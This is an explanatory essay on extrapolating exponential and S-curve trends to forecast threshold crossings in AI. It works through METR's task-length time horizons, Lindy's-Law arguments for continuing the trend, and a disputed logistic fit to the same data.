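# Extrapolating exponential trends in AI, and forecasting when they cross a threshold

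## Exponential growth, S-curves and the date a threshold is crossed

Forecasters extrapolate a trend by measuring how a quantity has grown so far, assuming it will keep growing by the same rule, and calculating its later values. People who study artificial intelligence rely heavily on this method because many measures of AI have grown by a roughly constant factor per period, including the computing power used to train a model and the length of the software tasks a model can finish. They often want to predict the threshold crossing, the date when a quantity first passes a level that matters, such as half of all new code. That date depends heavily on the growth rule they assume. Given the same two measurements, the rules in common use can produce dates more than twenty years apart.

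### Growth by a constant factor

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period of time. This growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Savings that earn 2% a year grow exponentially but take about 35 years to double. A company that gains a million customers every year does not grow exponentially, because a million is a smaller fraction of the total each year.

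The doubling time is the time such a quantity takes to double. With a present level $x_0$ and a doubling time $T$, the level after a time $t$ is

$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gives two shortcuts for estimating exponential growth. Something that grows by x% per period doubles in roughly 72/x periods, so growth of 6% a month means a doubling time of about a year. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand.

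Suppose AI writes 1% of a company's code, and six months later it writes 2%. A linear extrapolation adds one percentage point every six months, while an exponential one doubles the share. Both fit the two measurements exactly. One year after the first measurement, they differ by only one point, 3% against 4%. The gap grows to 5% against 16% after two years, and 7% against 64% after three.

A logarithmic plot makes the doubling easier to see. Its vertical axis marks equal ratios at equal distances, so the step from 1% to 2% is as tall as the step from 32% to 64%, and exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope depends only on the doubling time. Analysts usually estimate a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the measurements. The drawback is that a straight line looks as if it could go on forever, but a share can't exceed 100%.

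### The crossing date and its errors

To find when an exponential reaches a threshold $K$, set $x(t)$ equal to $K$ and solve for $t$. Dividing by $x_0$ gives $2^{t/T} = K/x_0$, and taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives

$$t = T \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{K}{x_0}\right)$$

The time until an exponential trend crosses a threshold is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left. Growing from 1% to 50% is a 50-fold increase, or 5.64 doublings, which takes about 34 months (2.8 years) if each doubling takes six months. The share stays below 10% for the first 20 of those months, then rises 40 points in the last 14.

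An error in the estimate of the present level changes the crossing date only slightly. If the true share today is 2% rather than 1%, one doubling has already happened, so the crossing comes one doubling time, or six months, sooner, at 2.3 years. If the true share is 0.5%, the crossing comes six months later, at 3.3 years. The shift is six months whether the threshold is 50% or 5%.

An error in the doubling time changes the wait by the same proportion, so it moves the date more when the threshold is further away. If the share doubles every 7.8 months, 30% longer than estimated, the wait grows from 2.8 years to 3.7. If it doubles every 4.2 months, the wait falls to 2.0 years. When the threshold is ten times the present level, a 30% error in the doubling time moves the date about as much as a twofold error in the level. For higher thresholds, the error in the doubling time moves the date more.

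METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a tenfold measurement error would change the arrival date of a given capability by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, and 3.3 times seven months is 23 months. Fitting the trend to data from 2024 and 2025 alone brought the date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. The choice of which years to extrapolate from therefore mattered slightly more than a tenfold measurement error would have.

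Slopes are often easier to measure than levels. A method that overstates every reading by the same factor raises the whole line on a logarithmic plot but leaves its slope unchanged. For example, a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's score together. For this reason, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind METR's figures, trust their slope more than their estimate for any single model.

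It also matters whether the forecaster is predicting a level or the date when a threshold will be crossed. The applied mathematician John D. Cook points out in *Trying to fit exponential data* (2025) that the uncertainty around an extrapolated straight line widens steadily, and that if the line is fitted to logarithms, the uncertainty on the original scale widens exponentially. His warning applies to predictions of levels. In the worked example, a forecaster who is unsure of the doubling time by 30% either way would predict a share 34 months from now of anywhere from 20% to an impossible 267%. Asked when the share will pass 50%, the same forecaster would give a range of 2.0 to 3.7 years, which is wide but still usable for planning.

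### Curves with a ceiling

The exponential in the example passes 100% after 3.3 years, so for a share it has to be wrong eventually. The simplest repair is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Growth on a logistic curve is proportional to two things at once, the level already reached and the room that remains:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right)$$

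Here $L$ is the ceiling and $r$ is the initial growth rate. While $x$ is much smaller than $L$, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. As $x$ approaches $L$, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it. Growth per period peaks at the inflection point, which on a logistic curve is at exactly half the ceiling.

Logistic growth in a share with a ceiling of 100% is easier to describe using odds, which are the share divided by what remains. A share of 25% has odds of 1 to 3, and a share of 50% has odds of 1 to 1. On a logistic curve with that ceiling, the odds grow exponentially without limit, while the share itself never reaches 100%. The crossing-date formula therefore still works with odds in place of levels. The wait is the doubling time of the odds multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold's odds to the present odds.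 The odds also form a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis, as an exponential does.

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99. Doubling them once gives 2 to 99, a share of 1.98%, which is close enough to the 2% the observers measured. The three rules then proceed as follows.

| Years from start | One point per half-year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
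| 1 | 3% | 4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 8% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 16% | 13.9% |
| 2.5 | 6% | 32% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 7% | 64% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 9% | above 100% | 72.1% |
| 5 | 11% | above 100% | 91.2% |

Turned round, so that the threshold comes first and the date second, the same three rules give these waits in years.

| Threshold | One point per half-year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
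| 10% | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 24.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 99% | 49.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

If the true curve is logistic, a straight-line forecast that adds one percentage point every six months puts the 50% mark 21 years too late, and it is already noticeably late at 10%. An exponential forecast gives almost the same dates as the logistic curve up to 10%, and its date for 50% is only six months off. The choice between exponential and logistic therefore matters little for forecasting when AI will do half of some kind of work, provided the doubling time is sound and the ceiling is 100%.

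The choice between an exponential and a logistic curve matters much more for high thresholds. The exponential rises from 50% to 99% in six months, while the logistic takes 3.3 years, as long as it took to rise from 1% to 50%. Someone who extends the exponential will therefore expect the job to be 99% done on the day the logistic reaches 50%. Forecasts that "nearly all" of something will soon be automated are much more exposed to this error than forecasts that "half" of it will be.

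Linear extrapolation, which was off by two decades when the share was 1%, becomes a good guide near the middle of an S-curve. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) quotes a description by Constance Crozier in which such curves begin exponentially, then rise linearly, and finally level off. In the example, the logistic share is gaining about 17 points per half-year when it passes 50%. A linear forecast from that point puts 70% 6.9 months away, and the curve gets there in 7.3. The same forecast puts 90% 14 months away, when it actually takes 19, which is too soon but tolerable. Exponential extrapolation was more accurate at 1% but is less accurate here, because it puts 90% only five months away.

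### Why early data cannot settle which curve it is

All this assumes that the forecaster knows the ceiling, but the early part of the curve contains very little information about it. In the equation above, the growth rate at any moment is the starting rate multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. Growth therefore runs at 99% of its starting rate when the curve is at 1% of the ceiling, and at 96% when it is at 4%. Detecting the ceiling from early data means detecting this small decline, and *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* derives the point in the same way. Ordinary measurement error easily hides the decline.

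In a second version of the example, the share can never exceed 20%, perhaps because the other 80% of the code sits in systems that no AI is allowed to touch. The share, divided by the gap between it and 20%, grows by a factor of 2.1 every half-year. This share reaches 2.0% after six months and 3.8% after a year, compared with 2.0% and 3.9% in the version with a ceiling of 100%. No one could distinguish the two curves with a survey of programmers, but the curve with the 100% ceiling passes 50% in 3.3 years, while the other never does because it stays below 20%.

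In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), Cook generated 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added small random errors, and asked standard software to recover the ceiling. The software found no answer when the points covered only the early part of the curve, up to about 12% of the ceiling, or when they stopped at the inflection point. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, it found answers ranging from 0.83 to 1.70 over repeated trials, and with points up to 95%, the range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18. Adding more points from the same part of the curve did not make the failed fits succeed. Cook's random errors were large relative to the earliest values, so cleaner data would have done somewhat better. But a reader who used a different method on 10,000 early observations reported that the ceiling was still poorly determined, even though the growth rate was estimated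 well.

A logistic curve has three unknowns, so in principle three exact readings determine it, but epidemics show how little that helps in practice. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of contagion under lockdown to Spain's active COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past closely, but its 95% range for the future ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially at a slower rate. The estimated chance of any lockdown-induced peak was 26%. Cases did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown the day after the data ended, so the peak hardly refutes the forecast. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on artificial data with no errors or gaps, the range of possible futures was still wide. They also caution that a curve that begins to bend may be approaching a ceiling or only changing from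 one exponential to a slower one.

A close fit to past data also does not help a forecaster choose between curves. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) fitted several growth curves to case counts from Shanghai, using more days of data each time. The forecast error fell steeply as days were added, but the fitting error barely changed, so a forecaster who looked only at the fit would have had no reason to trust the later forecasts more than the early ones.

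Fitted S-curves may also be biased in one direction. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, especially when the data are noisy, and advises forecasters to favour the answer with the highest ceiling. Cook's successful fits, however, erred further above the true ceiling than below it, so the bias probably depends on the procedure. Either way, an inflection point fitted just before or after the last data point deserves some suspicion.

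Knowledge from outside the data does help. A share cannot exceed 100%, and knowing this removes much of the difficulty, provided nothing stops the share's growth sooner. The length of task that a model can complete has no such natural limit, and neither, within reason, does a company's revenue.

### Four views of one rising curve

The measurements seldom show how a rising curve will continue, so people looking at the same curve rely on other reasons and reach four broad views.

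Some people would assume that the measured doubling time will hold and accept the date the formula gives. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* acknowledges that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that there is no reason to expect this to happen just when somebody is analysing it.

Others expect the curve to flatten because they think whatever has driven the growth is running out. They expect a threshold well above the present level to be crossed later than an exponential would predict, or never. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's task lengths in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) and found that its inflection point had already passed, though they concede that the data alone can't rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

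Some forecasters expect the doubling time to shorten, a pattern known as superexponential growth, mainly because they think AI systems will take over more of the work of improving AI. If they are right, even an exponential extrapolation gives too late a date for crossing the threshold.

The remaining view is compatible with any of these shapes. People who distrust the measure doubt that crossing the threshold will mean what the forecast assumed. METR's own *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organisation's test tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and warns that a model with an eight-hour score cannot necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work.

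## The view that the trend should be followed

Proponents of this view trust a steady trend, at least for the next few years, over a forecaster's feeling that it has gone far enough. They ask anyone who expects the trend to bend to explain why. Julian Schrittwieser made this case about AI in September 2025, as did Scott Alexander in May 2026. Both rely on METR's chart of time horizons, so the strength of their case depends partly on how METR builds that chart.

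### Reading a limit into today's errors

Schrittwieser is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, he compared the debate about AI with the first weeks of Covid-19. Anyone could extrapolate the case counts, yet politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as a remote possibility. He saw people making the same mistake about AI. They notice that a model that can write programs still makes errors, and conclude that it will never do the work as well as a person. Or they try two consecutive models, find little difference in conversation, and conclude that progress has stopped.

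If time horizons double every seven months, two models released two months apart differ by only 22%. Hardly anyone would notice that in a chat, so seeing no improvement doesn't show that progress has stopped. A model's errors are just as uninformative about future models. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. A task that takes a skilled person eight hours is 3.5 times as long, or 1.8 doublings away. GPT-5's failures on such tasks were therefore consistent with the trend, which also implied that a model would succeed on half of them about 13 months later.

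Schrittwieser also cited GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, to argue that the progress extends beyond software. Among other dated predictions, he said that models would be able to work through a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. His employer sells AI models, so he is not a neutral observer, but his extrapolation is simple enough for anyone to check.

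The comparison with Covid-19 is weaker than it looks. In early 2020 epidemiologists knew that cases were doubling because each infected person infected several others and almost everyone was still susceptible. That knowledge justified extending the curve and gave a rough idea of where it would have to stop. Nobody has a comparable explanation for why the length of tasks that models can finish should double at a steady rate. The pandemic is good evidence that intelligent people can ignore an obvious exponential, but poor evidence of how much longer the AI trend will continue.

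### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to fill that gap with a default for processes that forecasters do not understand. He grants that understanding the process is better. AI forecasters understand some parts of what they forecast, such as what data centres cost, but they cannot explain why larger models keep improving or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. For the parts they do not understand, he proposes Lindy's Law, the rule of expecting a process to continue for about as long as it already has.

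He asks the reader to imagine visiting two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and another that erupted ten minutes ago, while knowing nothing else about geysers. An eruption within the next hour seems quite likely at the recently active geyser. It seems very unlikely at the old one, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the very end of a very long cycle.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a trend has lasted $t$ years, and the observer has come upon it at a random moment of its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least $s$ more years only if that fraction is below $t/(t+s)$, so

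$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance of its lasting two more years is 7/9, and the chance of its ending sooner is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. The chance falls to one half when $s$ equals $t$, so the median forecast is seven more years. (Alexander says "on average", but under this formula the average remaining life is infinite, because a small share of trends would last enormously long.)

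The chance that the trend ends within two years depends on the start date, and Alexander calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary. The chance falls to 18% with a start date of 2017, the other date he mentions, and to 11% with 2010, which Kwa and colleagues cite as the start of the deep-learning era.

Dating the trend from 2024 is a bigger problem for his argument. When he explains the geysers, he bases the rule on the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's measurements have doubled much faster since 2024 than before. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. A forecaster who extends the faster recent trend cannot also rely on the seven-year record of the slower one. If 2024 was a change of shape, the present trend was only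 2.3 years old in May 2026, and its chance of ending within two more years was about 46%.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life is also doubtful, because people tend to examine a trend only after it has become impressive. Suppose instead that they observe it at a random moment in the second half of its life. For a trend that has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within the next two years then doubles to 44%, and the median remaining life falls from seven years to 2.3. Nobody knows how late in its life the AI trend attracted attention, so the size of this correction is a guess.

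Alexander's figure of 22% is therefore uncertain, and it covers a change in either direction, so part of it is the chance that the trend will steepen. The argument is stronger over short periods. Even if the trend began in 2024, the formula gives only an 18% chance that it will end within the next six months, and if it began in 2019 the chance is 7%. This supports his criticism of forecasters who expect a trend to bend immediately, as he says they did with birth rates, solar power and METR's own data, the last in an S-curve fit by Ge, Bastani and Bastani. He concludes that people who expect AI to level off below some worrying threshold should offer either a model of why it would or a reason for rejecting the default.

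### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as fast as they can. The tasks that Kwa and colleagues used in 2025 ranged from one-second steps to 30-hour jobs. They included picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

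METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. When METR has no usable human times for a task, an expert estimates the length. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite have such an estimate.

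Each model then attempts every task several times, with tools for running code, and every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline for each model with a logistic curve, the S-curve of the previous section turned downwards, with the logarithm of task length in place of time. In terms of odds, the curve is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

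where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$ the odds are even, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. METR's software looks for the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour has a $\beta$ of about 0.86. Its predicted chance of success on a ten-hour task is 36%, so its performance declines gradually beyond its 50% horizon.

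A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The hours in a horizon measure how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much sooner. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors listed as a common misreading the idea that a model with a five-hour horizon works for five hours.

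The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. In the 2025 paper, the slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they observe that the method does not force it onto the data, because the earlier steps do not use release dates.

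They do dispute whether each doubling is an equally large step. When they let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The values, and how fast they double

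GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. The table gives later values, in minutes, from METR's January 2026 revision.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

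Between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, leading models crossed the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian identified, which may have made the trend look faster in those years. That stretch cannot explain the growth that followed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or once every 113 days, and all of that growth was above the half-hour mark.

The January revision enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human completion times for only five of those. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure.

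This acceleration came mainly from the new tasks and from noise between runs. GPT-4's estimate went down by 35% and GPT-5's went up by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR believes the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite. The doubling time of about four months therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

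In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its software had been penalising steep curves, a common precaution against overfitting, which made every model's curve a little too shallow. This inflated the horizons of the strongest models, which fall to 50% success near the long end of the suite, where a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent values by up to 20% and changed older ones less. Because the correction was larger for newer models, it also slows the estimated trend, but only slightly. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's stayed the same, the doubling time between them would lengthen by about 5%.

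Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the suite had too few tasks that the model could not do. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes.

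The slope has been steadier than the individual values. In October 2026, Malo, Yu and Qiu of the University of Utah fitted a trend to METR's series in *The Customer Is the Builder*. They used models released up to April 2026 and left out any with a time horizon above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. They found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. The correction and the newest models had hardly changed the January figure of 131 days.

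### When the trend reaches a month of work

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as the threshold for their forecast. They did so partly because new employees begin to produce value after about that long, so a model with a one-month horizon might be able to learn how an organisation works, as a new employee does.

Claude Opus 4.5, a convenient starting point, has a horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is 10,020 minutes, or 31.3 times as long, so the horizon must double 4.97 times to reach it. The doubling time then determines the crossing date. The last column of the table applies Alexander's formula as of November 2025, where $t$ is the age of each trend at that point and $s$ is the wait.

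| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Wait | Crossing date | Chance that the trend lasts until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years | February 2027 | 61% |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years | September 2027 | 62% |
| 2019 | 207 days | 2.8 years | September 2028 | 71% |

The three dates span 19 months entirely because they assume different doubling times. Alexander's formula gives the three trends similar odds of lasting until their crossing dates, because the faster trends have shorter records but also need less time. If one accepts the formula, each trend is more likely than not to last that long.

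Errors in the starting value matter less, as the crossing-date formula implies. At 131 days per doubling, starting from the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 would delay the crossing by four months, and starting from the high end would bring it forward by five. Lowering the starting value by 20% would delay it by six weeks. Starting instead from Claude Opus 4.6's twelve hours gives crossing dates of January 2027, June 2027 and April 2028, so one unusually strong model brought the dates forward by one to five months.

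Malo and colleagues extended the fitted line, which is more careful than starting from a single record-holder. At a 50% success rate, their line since 2023 reaches a working month in September 2027, with a range of April 2027 to February 2028, and their line since 2019 reaches it in November 2028. If a model has to succeed 80% of the time, the dates move to September 2028 and August 2030. This delay of a year or more is as large as the difference made by most disagreements about the slope.

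In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for the crossing was mid-2029, later than the September 2028 in the table. They gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion. The doubling time is the same as in the table, but their fitted line ran below the best recent models, which explains most of the difference. They noticed that o3 was well above the line, but they had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, so they placed little confidence in the faster trend of those two years, which pointed to a crossing in early 2027.

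The faster trend predicted later models better. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that came later. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction, or nearly two doublings. These results are not independent, since METR tested the models on the same tasks and they came out within little more than a year. Still, someone who had followed the long trend would have forecast too low, and someone who had expected growth to slow would have been further off. The result fits less well with the idea of a steady trend, because a forecaster in early 2025 had to choose between two slopes, and the one with the longer record was too shallow.

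### Specific reasons to expect a change

Schrittwieser and Alexander both allow that there could be a specific reason to stop following the trend, and *METR Time Horizons* gives one. It attributes the fast growth since 2024 largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. AI companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. On this basis, the post forecast a return to the older seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027.

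A slowdown of that kind would delay the one-month date only a little, because most of the doublings needed to reach it would happen before growth slows. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, the post's figure for the recent trend, until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that. Counting from Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach one month in September 2027 instead of May 2027. The delay is longer for higher thresholds. A horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, would come in the autumn of 2029 instead of the late spring of 2028.

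The same post argues that continuing to scale up computing power at the present rate after about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Alexander's median of seven more years runs past that point, to 2033. A forecaster who accepts the cost argument is no longer ignorant about the process and should stop using the default for the years after 2030. The objection has little force against forecasts of a crossing in 2027 or 2028.

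From August to October 2026, METR researchers looked for nearer obstacles at Anthropic by examining its internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and by interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. They also said that their understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and that they had no confidence in the conclusion. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check it. A year without bottlenecks would cover the two earlier crossing dates in the table but not the one in September 2028.

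METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

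## The view that the curve will flatten

Some people who expect AI progress to flatten think measurements from 2025 and 2026 already show it slowing, a claim that has since been tested against newer models. Others accept that the trend has held so far, but doubt that companies can keep multiplying the computing power behind it every year, mostly after 2027.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

METR's researchers considered an S-curve in their original paper, but reported that its inflection point would lie far in the future. In February 2026 Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried again with newer data. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve past its inflection point is above half its ceiling, so if this one is right, the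 time horizon of leading models will never double again.

They also built a more elaborate model to explain why the growth had looked exponential. It treats a language model's ability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improved for years as companies scaled up data and model size, until the cost became prohibitive. The other is reasoning, which took off in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers. In symbols,

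$$h = \gamma_1 \cdot B(d) \cdot \bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \cdot R(d)\bigr)$$

where $h$ is the time horizon, $d$ is the release date, $B$ and $R$ are the base and reasoning abilities, and $R$ is zero for models that don't reason. Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for $B$ and $R$, and compared all their curves with METR's exponential by mean squared error. This is the gap between the curve and METR's value for each model, squared and then averaged over the models.

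| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

In the version with two S-curves, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. That version stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

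Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile existing exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential improvement plausible. They are less cautious in their conclusion, which describes progress as "plateauing or possibly linear", and in the title of the version they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as a position paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

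### Errors in minutes and errors in ratios

The S-curve's error is much lower, at 27 against 340. The paper gives no unit, but the size of the numbers implies squared minutes, which give the newest models nearly all the weight, so the gap mostly reflects how well each curve fits those models. METR put GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes at the time, so a curve that put it at zero would add only about 2 to the mean squared error. A curve that missed GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20% would add 50.

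METR fitted its line to logarithms, so a 20% error counts the same for every model, and on that scale the exponential explains 98% of the variation. Its fit therefore depends on six years of models, while the S-curve depends mainly on those from 2025. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, compared with two for the exponential, and Ge and colleagues scored every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge both problems and call the comparison "not fair".

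The last row of the table gives another reason to distrust these errors. If $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, the model with two exponentials becomes METR's single exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well, but its error is eight times larger. The shape of the curve can't explain the difference, so it must arise because Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the time horizons. The error of 204 for the pair of S-curves comes from the same procedure, so it is little help in judging whether S-curves fit the data better than METR's line does.

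METR's more basic reason for not fitting a logistic curve is that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. Without such a sign, the data don't determine the ceiling, as in Cook's experiments.

### How the next models scored

The published numbers imply that the fitted ceiling is below about five and a quarter hours. With a mean squared error of 27 over 15 models, the curve can't miss any model by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a time horizon of 137 minutes, so the curve was at most about 157 minutes on that date, and lower at the inflection point. The ceiling is twice the curve's value at the inflection point, so it is less than twice 157 minutes.

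Claude Opus 4.5 had come close to that limit before the paper appeared. METR added the model to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but it is not among the 15 models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, just over twice GPT-5's. Under the S-curve, no doubling was possible after August 2025. Including Opus 4.5 would probably have moved the inflection point later, though a single noisy value could not refute the curve.

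Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint. Its corrected value of about 12 hours is more than twice the highest ceiling the curve could have had. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Ge and colleagues used METR's older set of 170 tasks. When METR (2026) moved to its present tasks, GPT-5's value rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If the change also raised Claude Opus 4.6's value by 55%, its value on the older tasks would be nearly eight hours, which is still above the ceiling.

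The uncertainty about task lengths is harder to remove. METR estimates that 80% of its expert guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the scores of models near the top of the range. One attempt at a correction lowered leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Only a cut close to 60%, which would lower Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 hours, would bring that model back under the curve's ceiling. When Claude Mythos Preview was added in May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which is three times the ceiling.

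In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander awards the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for misidentified S-curves. His evidence is a chart with a star marking the next model released after the analysis. He calls the curve the authors' prediction of the likely path, ignoring their caveat. But the authors state in their conclusion that growth is plateauing, so it is fair to check that claim against later models, and the single S-curve failed that check within weeks.

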